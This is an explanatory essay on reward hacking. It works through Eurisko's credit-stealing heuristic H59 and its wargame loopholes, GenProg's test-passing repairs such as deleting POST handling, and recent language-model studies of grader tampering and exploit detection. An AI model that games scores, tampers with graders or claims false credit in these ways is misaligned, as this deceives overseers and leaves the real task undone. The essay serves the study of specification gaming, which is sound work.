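# Patching reward loopholes after they appear: what Eurisko and GenProg show about learned AI systems

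## What it means to patch an exploit

Many computer programs search for solutions by scoring candidates, keeping those with high scores and repeating the process. Sometimes a candidate scores highly without doing what its designers intended. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, defines it as getting reward in a way that works but nobody intended.

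The usual response to an exploit is to close the gap that let the candidate through and run the search again. People disagree about how long this will keep working as searches grow stronger, and they cite two old systems as evidence. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat reported in 1983, was a program that wrote its own rules of thumb. GenProg, a program from 2009, repairs bugs in other programs.

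### A sorting task

Suppose a programmer uses an automated search to find a program that sorts lists of numbers. The search is the *optimiser*, the process that looks for whatever scores highest on a given measure. Each candidate program gets a *score*, here the share of test lists on which it passes. The code that computes the score is the *grader*, and this grader checks only that each number in the output is at least as large as the number before it.

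Suppose a test scores a sorting program by checking that no two numbers in its output are out of order. A program that always returns an empty list gets full marks, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that GenProg once produced such a program. A *loophole* is the gap between what the score measures and what the programmer wanted. An *exploit* is a particular behaviour that uses the loophole to score well, such as returning an empty list. A *patch* is a change that the overseers make to close an exploit they have seen.

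The obvious patch is to reject empty outputs. The next run might then return the single number 0, which is also in order. If the programmer requires the output to be as long as the input, a list of zeros passes. If every output number must also occur in the input, the program can repeat the smallest input number to reach the required length. These loopholes close once the grader also checks that the output is a rearrangement of the input, because only the correctly sorted list passes both this check and the order check. But a program could still pass without sorting by storing the answers to the test lists or overwriting the grader.

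In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define the gap formally. For an input *x* and an output *y*, *r\**(*x*, *y*) represents what the designers want and *r̃*(*x*, *y*) is the score. The difference, Δ = *r\** − *r̃*, is the "proxy gap". On the order-only test, an empty output has *r̃* = 1 and *r\** = 0. They say reward hacking happens when optimisation systematically shifts a system towards outputs that raise *r̃* and lower *r\**. They attribute this to compression. A grader reduces many different behaviours to one number, so a correct sort and an empty list get the same score, even though the sort is harder to produce.

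### Two kinds of optimiser

Genetic programming evolves computer programs from a starting population, which is often random. The computer runs each program, compares its behaviour with some ideal and records the result as a score called *fitness*. It then picks parents, favouring those with high fitness, and makes new programs from them. *Crossover* builds a child from randomly chosen parts of two parents, and *mutation* alters a randomly chosen part of one. The children form the next generation, and the cycle repeats until some program is good enough or time runs out. The experimenter controls what evolves only through the fitness score and the limits on what programs may do. The result is code, which a person can read, edit or throw away. GenProg works this way, and its fitness score depends on how many tests a program passes.

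Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a mapping from situations to actions. The learner acts, receives a score called *reward*, and changes so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Nobody tells it which actions are right. An action may lead to reward only much later, so training aims for high total reward over time. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, which learns through small changes to its weights, the many numbers that determine its behaviour. Language models first learn from large amounts of text, then from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Their reward may come from a model trained to predict human preferences, another AI acting as judge, or an automatic check such as software tests. An exploit that a policy has learned is somewhere in the weights, so it can't be removed by deleting a line of code.

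### The repair loop

Patching an exploit is a loop in which any step can go wrong. The optimiser finds an exploit, people notice it, work out what made it possible, and write a patch, and then the search runs again.

A search that misses an exploit can be counted as a failure, because people can only patch what turns up. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained on NetHack, a dungeon game, to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, far more than earlier methods, by staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations. The hallucinations made nearby monsters change their appearance at random, and when one looked like the Oracle, the reward code registered success. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this exploit, so their clean record was very weak evidence that the reward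 code was sound.

Exploits are hard to notice because they look like progress. Researchers who trained agents to fight small battles in the game StarCraft II saw rewards rising and thought all was well until they watched the games. The agents were running out of the area that the training software controlled, at which point the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. Nobody can watch every attempt when a language model trains on code, and developers increasingly use other models as evaluators. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested how well such models spot exploits, using 517 recorded attempts and 54 categories of exploit. The best model, GPT-5.2, detected 63% when it could compare attempts and 45% when it judged each in isolation. Those figures date from January 2026, and newer models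 may well do better.

A result can look suspicious without revealing its cause. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm. The fault was in the physics simulator, where a large enough force overflowed the computer's number format and became zero, which the grader scored as a gentle landing. In a robotics experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, a network set the physical forces acting on two agents and was rewarded for a larger difference between their results. The network seemed to tell the agents apart and push harder on one of them, but the researchers never fully established how.

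A patch can be too narrow. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes automatically written patches that addressed the visible wording of a reward but not the mechanism of the exploit, so later behaviour complied with the wording and continued the exploit. A patch can also be too broad, as with the rule against empty outputs in the sorting task, which would fail a correct program whenever the input list was empty. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) therefore treats the effect on honest solutions as something to check after every repair.

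The same paper explains why the search for exploits has to be repeated. In its audit, three leading models looked for exploits in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks and found different ones within the same task, so blocking one can leave others open. When preparing training tasks for the language model *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its developers had a dedicated "hack agent" attack the tasks, closed the exploits it found, and repeated the process until it found none. How reassuring that last round is depends on how good the hack agent is at finding exploits compared with the model that will later train on the tasks.

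### Where a repair can go

The rearrangement check in the sorting task repairs **the score or tests**. In a real case, a programmer rewarded an agent playing *Pokémon Red* for seeing unfamiliar screens. The agent stayed in the first town beside some animated water and flowers because the animation kept producing new images. Raising the threshold for what counted as new was enough to get it to explore.

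Designers can instead change **the rules of the environment**. The StarCraft researchers altered the logic at the edge of the battlefield so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. They could have changed the score instead, by deducting points whenever it did. Dharna and colleagues concede that the distinction between these two kinds of repair is fuzzy, because the score and the environment together define the task.

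A grader is also a physical or digital object that an optimiser with enough access can alter, so another possible repair is to strengthen **the boundary that protects the grader**. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential paper on the problem, suggested isolating an agent from its reward signal in a sandbox, but warned that careful engineering would not catch every bug. Lenat made a repair of this kind after one of Eurisko's rules took credit for other rules' discoveries. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained language-model agents on coding tasks, changed the environment by removing leaked solutions from the tasks and also protected the test files against tampering. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately gave a model write access to the environment that evaluated it, so that the model could corrupt the grader and get a high score whether or not its answer was correct.

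All of these repairs change something other than what the optimiser produces. With a learned policy, developers can also try to change **the weights**. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested several ways of doing so on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. One was to penalise the model whenever the experimenters detected hacking during reinforcement learning. Another was to delete every example of hacking from the worked answers the model trained on beforehand, then run the same reinforcement learning. After the deletion, hacking stayed near zero throughout, even though the loophole was still open. Both methods depend on someone noticing which attempts were hacks.

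Repairs differ in how much they cover as well as in where they go. A forum post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and the list keeps growing one colour at a time. A rule against breaking any vase would have covered every colour. A change that removes a whole class of exploits, as this rule does, is a *structural fix*. Whether a fix is structural depends on which class of exploits is meant. The rearrangement check excludes every wrong output in the sorting task, but it doesn't stop a program from overwriting the grader. Repairs to the boundary also vary in how much they cover. Write-protecting one named file is a patch, whereas moving the whole grader to a machine that only receives finished outputs is a structural fix for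 tampering.

### The argument from precedent

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* granted that designers of relatively simple systems could correct reward hacks in the ordinary course of development, without too much harm. It doubted that this would last. One might think, it noted, that each hack is just one designer's mistake, to be remedied by choosing a better objective in that case; it argued that the mistakes have general causes. Ten years later Wang and colleagues state flatly that ad-hoc patches are insufficient. The argument from precedent reaches the same conclusion from history:

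1. People fixed the early exploits one at a time.
2. New exploits followed the fixes.
3. A more capable optimiser finds exploits faster than people can patch them.
4. Learned systems resemble the early ones in the relevant respects.

Therefore case-by-case patching will not keep capable learned systems to their intended tasks.

The history of one-at-a-time fixes comes largely from collections such as the one by Lehman and colleagues, who report that GenProg's experimenters changed the fitness function or banned certain behaviours, and eventually got properly debugged programs.

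Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, gives the standard account of why new exploits should follow a patch. Suppose an AI maximises some measure *U*₁ and finds a behaviour *X*₁ that its designers dislike. They add a penalty that covers *X*₁, giving a new measure *U*₂, and this seems to work at first. Then the AI becomes more capable and gains more options. The best option under *U*₂ is now likely to be *X*₂, a behaviour very similar to *X*₁ that the penalty doesn't cover. In the entry's example, an AI built to produce human happiness plans to give people heroin. After a ban on heroin it turns to cocaine, and after a ban on all known drugs it looks for a new one.

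The entry lists three conditions for this pattern. The system must be running a search that can find a similar option when one is blocked, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the similar options, and the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses is too simple to meet the second condition. Chess is rich enough but fails the third, because a chess program can identify a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of a good position. A commenter on the vase post offered Eurisko, which played a naval wargame, as a real case of the pattern, with changes to the game's rules as the "patches".

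Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) support the premise about capability in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings and varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their networks. Under five of the nine rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true objective, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. One traffic simulation rewarded average speed instead of short journey times. Smaller networks merged their cars onto the highway, while larger ones stopped the cars permanently on the slip road, which kept all the other traffic moving fast. Nobody patched the rewards during these runs, so they are evidence of how exploitation grows with capability, but not of how fast people could respond.

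For the comparison between old and new systems to hold, both their exploits and what happens after a repair must be similar. Dharna and colleagues argue that complex learning systems in general produce such surprises, not just evolutionary ones. They point to an evolutionary algorithm that flipped a six-legged robot onto its back so that it could move without its feet touching the ground. Years later, a method built on reinforcement learning had a simulated humanoid drop to the floor and push itself along with its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. Repairs are harder to compare, because neither Eurisko nor GenProg had a policy whose weights anyone could retrain.

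## Eurisko: two exploits and two kinds of repair

Eurisko supplies two cases with little in common, though people usually cite it as one precedent. In the first, a rule took credit for other rules' discoveries, and Lenat responded by putting part of the code out of the rules' reach. In the second, Eurisko designed a fleet that won a wargame tournament. The organisers changed the tournament's rules, and Eurisko won again with a very different fleet. Lenat reported both cases in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program, and most of what anyone knows about them comes from him.

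### Rules that edit rules

Eurisko grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), which Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctorate. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. One of them advised trying a more general version of any concept that had few examples. AM worked its way from sets to numbers, but the share of good ideas among its new concepts then fell from 62.5% to below 10%, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), an article that draws on interviews with Lenat. Lenat thought the heuristics suited sets but not numbers, so Eurisko would have to find new heuristics as well as new concepts.

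Eurisko stores all its knowledge as *units*, records with named *slots*. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the wargame, has slots for the categories it belongs to, a table of its chances of hitting a target, and the unit's creator. A slot called Worth holds a number from 0 to 1000. The energy gun's Worth started at 500, then fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make the gun harmless. A companion slot rates how useful the unit has been to Eurisko itself, for example how little computing time it has wasted and how many of its variations turned out well. Other things being equal, Eurisko chose to run rules with higher Worth.

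Heuristics are units too, so one heuristic can work on another. Lenat gives the example of H12, a heuristic with several conditions joined by "and". Because H12 had often succeeded, another heuristic proposed generalising it, and a third did so by replacing "and" with "or". Eurisko then considered the new version much more often but found it useful no more often. The program deleted it and wrote its own patches, several rules that would each have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, another forbade generalising that slot at all, and another forbade changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these rules were bound to be too broad, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. The narrow rule about "and" and "or" survived, along with a variant of the ban on generalising.

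Lenat took about six years to get this far. In early versions, a heuristic had one IF part and one THEN part, each a long piece of code, and almost any change to either produced a useless rule. He split these parts into dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3. After that, a small change often produced a sensible rule.

While Eurisko worked on the wargame, Lenat reviewed its results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run. He deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked.

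### H59 and the protected code

One of the first heuristics Eurisko made, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but at first he couldn't see what was so good about it. He monitored it closely and found that whenever a new conjecture appeared with a high Worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers, even though it had discovered nothing.

Eurisko's Worth score was supposed to track how useful a heuristic was, but a rule could get credit for a discovery without having contributed to it. Lenat noticed the exploit because a Worth of 999 stood out and he wanted to know what such a highly rated rule was doing. A rule that got credit for only one discovery in ten might have sat unnoticed in the middle of the rankings for a long time.

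Deleting H59 would have left the process that made it running, and that process could have made another rule like it. Lenat could also have added a check that no rule was credited with a discovery it hadn't made. But Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, which would have included the check. If a rule disabled the check by accident, the search would again favour rules that received false credit. Lenat writes that this whole type of trick "turned out to be particularly difficult to prevent".

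Lenat had seen full access cause damage in another case. When he gave Eurisko units about Lisp, the language it was written in, it rediscovered the concept of an *atom*, one of Lisp's basic objects. It could then overwrite part of the atoms' internal data and so wreck the environment it was running in. He reports that this was hard to prevent once Eurisko had the ability.

He eventually dealt with H59 by adding a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. This fix is structural because it prevents any rule from rewriting the safeguards, rather than targeting H59 or a particular false claim. Developers rely on the same idea when they keep test files out of a language model's reach during training.

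How much the fix covered depends on what was inside the protected level, which Lenat doesn't say. H59 had written a name into a slot, as legitimate rules do when they create something, without rewriting any safeguard. To stop it, the protected code would have had to record the credit itself, or at least check each claim. This kind of protection also doesn't correct a badly chosen score. If Worth had favoured trivial conjectures, a rule that produced hundreds of them could have scored well without touching protected code.

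Lenat seems to have lost little by the fix. He had originally made Eurisko's control code editable so that the program could improve it, but its attempts had "always resulted in bugs". He reports no later exploit of the H59 type, but he gives no figures for how long Eurisko ran with the protection in place or how many new rules it made in that time. The case shows that he preferred a boundary to a growing list of prohibitions, and why, but it is weaker evidence that the boundary held.

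In Johnson's slightly different version, Lenat noticed that the Worth of a newly made heuristic kept rising during a run. The heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its name into their "My Creator" slots. In Lenat's paper, H59 acts as each new conjecture appears and adds itself as one discoverer among several, whereas Johnson's heuristic goes back over concepts that already exist. Johnson gives the heuristic no number and leaves out the repair. The timing matters for anyone trying to rebuild the bug, because a check at the moment of creation would catch the behaviour only in Lenat's version. In both versions, the heuristic gets false credit for highly rated work.

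Lenat follows H59 with a bug he found even stranger. As part of what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko came up with the heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko picked it as one of the first to delete, which ended the problem. The rule wasn't an exploit, since it gained no score by what it did, and nobody repaired anything. If Eurisko had deleted heuristics in a different order, it could have lost much of its learned knowledge before reaching this rule.

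### The fleet of 1981

The second case is a wargame called Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science-fiction game *Traveller*. Each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than a hundred pages of rules about costs and trade-offs. Designing a ship involves about 50 choices, such as the thickness of its armour and the types of its weapons, and a fleet may have up to 100 ships. The battles need little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually wins. Lenat had never played the game or seen anyone play it.

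He added 146 units to Eurisko by hand to describe the game. The one for the energy gun is dated 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's publisher, Game Designers' Workshop, had run a mathematical model of the game and concluded that about twenty giant ships were best. Most of the human entrants brought similar fleets.

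Eurisko then repeated a cycle:

1. It altered the fleet, for example by changing the number of ships, their size or their weapons, and discarded any design that broke the rules.
2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It listed the differences between winner and loser and framed several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winning design.
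4. It tested those rules against records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that followed one of them and broke the others, and made them fight.
5. It used the surviving rules to guide the next alterations.

Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all three but lowered their Worth, and tried a very different design in case it was stuck at a local optimum. The early changes were random, but patterns soon emerged. Fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour. According to Johnson, the winning fleet came out of about 10,000 simulated battles.

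A *Traveller* magazine printed the result, and players later copied the listing to a mailing list, where Munn, Clark and colleagues discussed it in 1995 (*HG Starships*). The roles below are partly players' deductions, including some from Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), in which a hobbyist tries to sort fact from legend.

| Class | Number | Size in tons | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Main battle line: slow, heavily armoured, many small missile batteries |
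| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Probably a tender that carried other ships |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Unclear; carried a heavy gun |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Destroyer of small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | Small, agile and very hard to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Small fighter |

The fleet's success depended almost entirely on its 75 armoured ships. An enemy with twenty giant guns could sink at most about twenty ships in an exchange of fire, however small those ships were. Lenat describes a typical battle in which the enemy went from 20 ships to 15, then 11, then 1 after two more exchanges, and then none. Eurisko's fleet went from 96 to 81, then 70, then 46. It always lost more ships than it sank, but it had enough to outlast the enemy.

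Some of the fleet's other strengths came from quirks in the rules. A typical ship had about 50 weapon batteries, including a single laser that was useless in combat. It was there to absorb damage, because of how the rules turned hits into lost equipment. A hit on the crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 aboard and the ship fought on as before.

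The most powerful trick combined two rules. In one simulated battle, a hopeless fleet included a tiny, agile ship that nothing could hit, round after round. Eurisko made such "lifeboats" a standard part of its fleets. The rules also let a player withdraw damaged ships from the front line and repair them. A losing fleet could therefore leave only its unhittable ship in front, repair the rest behind it, and start the battle again. It could do this any number of times and fight to the end only when it was ahead. Eurisko also found a ship that could destroy lifeboats, a slow one with a single weapon that glanced off armour but was very easy to aim.

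The tournament took place in San Mateo, California, over the July 4 weekend, with six knockout rounds. Lenat's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing. In the final he met a fleet much like his own, with heavy armour and few large weapons, but it had no lifeboat and no weapon that could hit one. Lenat explained what he would do if he were losing, and the opponent did the sums and surrendered.

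### New rules and a nearly opposite fleet

Among other rule changes for 1982, the organisers banned the repair of damaged ships during a battle, which left the unhittable ship with almost no value. The ban was well aimed because it dealt with every fleet that might hide behind a lifeboat, not just Eurisko's, but it did nothing about the other loopholes. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft filed that February by one of the people working on the rules, shows that the trouble went beyond a single fleet. Housman wrote that the winners of 1981 had been "Rocks", ships built inside hollowed-out asteroids, armed with nuclear missiles. He expected both the Rocks and the missiles to gain further advantage, and he noted that some games had run for more than 400 turns without a result.

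For 1982 Eurisko designed a fleet of mostly very fast ships with no armour. The fleet again had many ships and no large weapons, although the new rules made large weapons much cheaper. Lenat says experienced players jeered at it, as they had at the first. The fleet won, and this time a ship with practically no defence decided the final, where the opponent again resigned without firing.

Many of Eurisko's best designs and specific design rules were now illegal or useless, but Lenat reports that most of its general heuristics about the game still held. He singles out the heuristic that the right choice in almost all fleet-design decisions is nearly, but not quite, extreme. In 1981 this had meant 96 ships out of a possible 100 and an agility just above the minimum. In 1982 it quickly led Eurisko to the ship with almost no defence.

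Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. He said that wouldn't have been long enough to find a winning fleet in the first year. If so, the patch removed the designs but left most of the learning that had produced them, and the second search was faster than the first. This is Eurisko's best evidence that a capable optimiser can outpace the people patching its loopholes. However, Housman's draft survives in Lenat's computer directory with a date of 4 February, five months before the tournament, so Lenat may have known for some time what kind of changes to expect.

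The change of fleet only partly fits Arbital's account of the nearest unblocked strategy, in which a blocked behaviour is replaced by a very similar one. The second fleet resembled the first in its numbers and small weapons, but was its opposite in speed and armour. Part of that reversal may have had nothing to do with the patch. Players in the forum thread *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* point out that the rulebook had already scheduled the permitted technology level to rise from 12 in 1981 to 13 in 1982 and 14 in 1983. One of them adds that engine power, and therefore agility, is much cheaper at level 13. A search that started from scratch under the 1982 rules might have moved towards faster ships even if nobody had banned repairs.

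In the preceding paper of the same series, Lenat wrote that the new rules had introduced more loopholes than they removed. His example was a damaged ship that sank itself to avoid slowing the rest of the fleet. He gave no count of the loopholes, and a list of what Eurisko found under each set of rules would have been far better evidence than two victories.

The rules for 1983 were to ban *drop tanks*, external fuel tanks that a ship can throw away. All the larger ships in the 1981 fleet had used them. Fleets had to be able to jump a certain distance through space, and drop tanks met that requirement cheaply but left the ships stranded after the battle. In his paper, Lenat expected the ban to force a complete redesign and looked forward to it. By 1984 he was telling Johnson that the organisers had asked him to stay away and would have discontinued the tournaments if he had entered and won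 again. The precedent therefore contains one full cycle of exploit, patch and new exploit, followed by a second patch that was never tested against Eurisko.

The ban on drop tanks was also the narrowest kind of repair. Players in another thread, *What is a Safari Ship?*, suggest what a broader repair might have been. If surviving ships had been required to travel to the next battle under their own power, a fleet that could make only one jump would have forfeited the second round. Drop tanks could have stayed legal, and the rule would also have discouraged any other design that worked for only one battle.

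Lenat writes that Eurisko found "unrealistic loopholes" and few if any insights into real naval design, and that this was no drawback because his aim was to win. From the organisers' point of view the fleets were exploits, but Eurisko was doing the task Lenat had set, whereas H59 did something that nobody involved had intended. The tournaments therefore show how well a rulebook holds up against an opponent that is looking for gaps, but not how often a program with some other job will find one by accident.

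The opponent was Lenat working with Eurisko. By the time of the paper, Eurisko had spent 1,300 hours of computing time on the game, and Lenat had reviewed its output about every 12 hours of machine time. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. He says Eurisko produced all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of the program's time.

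### How far the story holds up

Almost everything above comes from Lenat, either in print or through Johnson, and he is the only witness for H59. The tournaments were public, so some of that story can be checked, with mixed results.

The printed listing supports the outline of Lenat's account. Most of the 96 ships have heavy armour, small weapons and an agility of 2. One of the players writing with Munn and colleagues worked out for himself from the listing that the many weak extra weapons must be a kind of armour, because the defender could choose which system in a category a hit destroyed. That agrees with Lenat's explanation of the useless lasers. The magazine called the fleet the "most unique" but didn't mention a computer.

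Lenat's details fit the listing less well. He describes one small, purely defensive ship, but the listing has seven Wasps, each with heavy armour and a missile battery. He also says the ship for killing lifeboats had no armour, but the listing gives it some. The main class has a crew of 131, and no class with a recorded crew has 101. The crew trick may belong to the 1982 fleet or to a design that Lenat never entered, but nobody seems to have found a listing of the 1982 fleet. Hobby Pages looked for one, as did Pete in *Eurisko and TCS*, a forum thread where players try to reconstruct both tournaments.

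Players also dispute how much Lenat won. He wrote that the 1981 victory made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States. Hobby Pages found that three such tournaments were held that year, in California, New Jersey and Wisconsin, each with a different winner and no play-off between the winners. Its author thinks Eurisko would have beaten the other two, whose fleets were conventional. This account is hard to reconcile with Housman's draft, which refers to "Rocks" winning tournaments, in the plural.

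Some players say the 1981 fleet should never have qualified, because its ships needed drop tanks to make the required jump. The rules quoted in Pete's thread support Lenat, since they required a squadron to be capable of the jump but not to be able to leave again. The case of the ship that sank itself is more doubtful. Another player in the thread says the written rules had no provision for scuttling a ship, so either a referee allowed it on the day or the story is wrong. Pete accepts the swarm of armoured ships as fair play but thinks the lifeboat trick went "way over the line".

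Several players doubt that anyone banned Lenat. In *Eurisko & Trillion Credit Squadron Tournaments*, a discussion that doomhunk started, one player says that the organisers persuaded Lenat not to enter. Another suspects that some of the yearly changes were routine and not a response to Eurisko. This is clearly right for the technology levels. Lenat's claim that the ban on repairs was a response is plausible, given Housman's complaint about games that wouldn't end, but Lenat's paper is the only source that says so directly.

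It is unclear whether Eurisko was needed to find the loopholes. Its critics among the players say that the game had been tested too little and that any program that fought enough battles would have found its weaknesses. A defender replies that if this had been so easy in 1981, other competitors would have done it. The runner-up very nearly did, since he brought a similar armoured fleet and, as far as anyone has reported, had no Eurisko. A good human player could therefore find the main weakness in the rules, though perhaps not the lifeboat trick. This is awkward for the argument about patching, because if ordinary players could find the loopholes, the organisers' difficulties had more to do with the rulebook than with the power of the optimiser.

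Doubts about Lenat's reporting began with AM. In a 1984 critique, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that AM's performance was impressive but that its techniques were too obscure for other researchers to build on. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* attributes part of the trouble to Lenat's informal pseudocode, which led critics to misunderstand the program. Lenat answered the critique in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. He had already conceded in the 1983 paper that AM had been making small changes to short pieces of Lisp, which often produced good mathematics because Lisp and mathematics are closely related. Seen this way, he wrote, it looked "much more like a fluke that AM worked". The critique concerned AM, but the same difficulty applies to Eurisko's H59, whose code Lenat never printed.

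For decades nobody could check, because Lenat kept Eurisko's source code to himself and later said he had no copy. The code turned up in November 2023, as White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Lenat's thesis mentioned the names of AM's files, and a search for them led to an archive of Stanford's old computer system. Lenat's directory there was password-protected until his death earlier that year. It contained AM, Eurisko and files about *Traveller*. In *EURISKO*, another programmer, seveno4, has since published instructions for running the program on a modern revival of the Lisp system it was written for. White_Flame reports that the program needed almost no changes.

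Neither of them reports a run that produced H59 or a winning fleet. Lenat did the *Traveller* searches on Xerox machines, so the Stanford files may not include the heuristics Eurisko built up there. But people can now read the code that assigned Worth and credit, and look for the protected level Lenat described in a single sentence.

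## GenProg: how evolved programs passed tests without doing the task

GenProg is better documented than Eurisko. Its creators published the algorithm, its settings and its success rates. In 2013 one of them, Westley Weimer, also gave a frank talk about evolved programs that passed their tests but were still broken, or were broken in a new way. He said less about what the team did next.

### From failing tests to a small change

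GenProg takes a C program with a known bug and two sets of tests. The program starts out passing all the *positive tests*, which cover things it already does correctly, and failing all the *negative tests*, which trigger the bug.

Two papers set out the search in 2009: *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, by Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, and *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair*, by Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues. It runs as follows:

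1. GenProg runs the program on all the tests and records which statements each test executes. A statement is a unit such as an assignment, a function call or a whole loop. Statements that only the negative tests reach get a weight of 1, and statements that both kinds of test reach get a weight close to 0. GenProg never changes the others.
2. It makes 40 copies of the program and mutates them. A mutation deletes a statement, inserts another statement after it, or swaps two statements, and it is likelier to hit statements with a high weight. GenProg doesn't write new statements. It copies them from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a program with a missing check often has a similar check somewhere else.
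3. It compiles each candidate, runs it on the tests and computes its fitness. A candidate that doesn't compile gets zero.
4. It discards the worse half of the candidates and crosses each survivor with the original program, which undoes some of the survivor's changes. It then mutates parents and children to make the next generation.
5. It stops when a candidate passes every test, or when it reaches a set number of generations.
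6. It strips the successful candidate of every change that it can remove without failing a test.

The fitness of a candidate *P* is a weighted sum of the tests it passes:

*fitness*(*P*) = *w*₁ × (positive tests passed) + *w*₂ × (negative tests passed)

Weimer and colleagues set *w*₁ to 1 and *w*₂ to 10, so fixing the bug counted for much more than preserving any one thing the program could already do.

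Their smallest example is a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*. It repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until *b* reaches zero, then prints *a*. If *a* is zero at the start, the program correctly prints *b*, but then it carries on into the loop and subtracts zero from *b* for ever. With one positive and one negative test, three versions of the program score as follows:

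| Version | Input 1071 and 1029 (answer 21) | Input 0 and 55 (answer 55) | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Passes | Fails: never stops | 1 |
| Always prints *b* and stops | Fails: prints 1029 | Passes | 10 |
| Stops after printing *b* if *a* is zero | Passes | Passes | 11 |

The version that always prints *b* scores ten times as much as the original, although it can no longer do most of what the program is for. GenProg rejects it only because it fails the positive test. Without that test, it would get full marks and the search would stop.

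In the paper's example, the successful candidate adds two statements after the one that prints *b*. The first ends the program, so the second, which subtracts *b* from *a*, never runs. GenProg removes unnecessary changes like this by trying to remove large groups, then smaller groups, then single changes, until removing any one of those left would make a test fail. Here only the statement that ends the program remains. Because this clean-up relies on the same tests as the search, it can also remove a change that protects behaviour the tests don't cover.

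Weimer and colleagues tried the method on ten programs totalling 63,000 lines of code. For each program, they got a *GenProg repair*, a changed version that passed all the tests. Between 5% and 100% of attempts succeeded, depending on the program. A successful attempt took about three minutes on average and scored only 37 candidates. Eurisko searched far more for its fleet, so GenProg was a weak optimiser by comparison when it produced its early exploits. These exploits were often easy to find because one mutation in three deletes a statement, and deleting the code that contains a bug can stop the bug.

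*Current challenges in automatic software repair* (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, 2013) describes a later, more efficient version of GenProg. It stored each candidate as a list of edits and scored it on a random sample of the positive tests, running the full set only on candidates that passed everything in the sample. The search still stopped when a candidate passed all the tests, with no other requirement.

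### Functions that no test covered

In his 2013 talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer compares automated repair to a child who gets into the bath but doesn't wash because nobody said to. His first example dates from what he calls GenProg's "Day 1".

The program was nullhttpd, a small web server. Browsers send it GET requests to fetch pages and POST requests to submit data, such as a completed form. A POST request includes the length of its data, and the server used that number without checking it. An attacker could send a negative number and use the resulting error to take control of the machine. None of the five positive tests submitted any data. GenProg stopped the attack by removing the server's ability to handle POST requests, and the changed program passed every test.

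*GenProg*, the fuller account Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues published in 2012, explains that the search went that way because only the negative test executed the code for POST requests. All of that code therefore had the highest weight, and deleting it was the quickest way to pass.

The patch was a sixth test, which submitted some data and checked the reply. GenProg then found a repair that sent POST data through another part of the server, where the code already checked that the length was greater than zero. The human developers had instead added a check where the bug occurred, but GenProg's repair also fixed the bug and kept the POST function. The new test made deletion fail, and because it executed the POST code, it also lowered the weights there, which changed the search.

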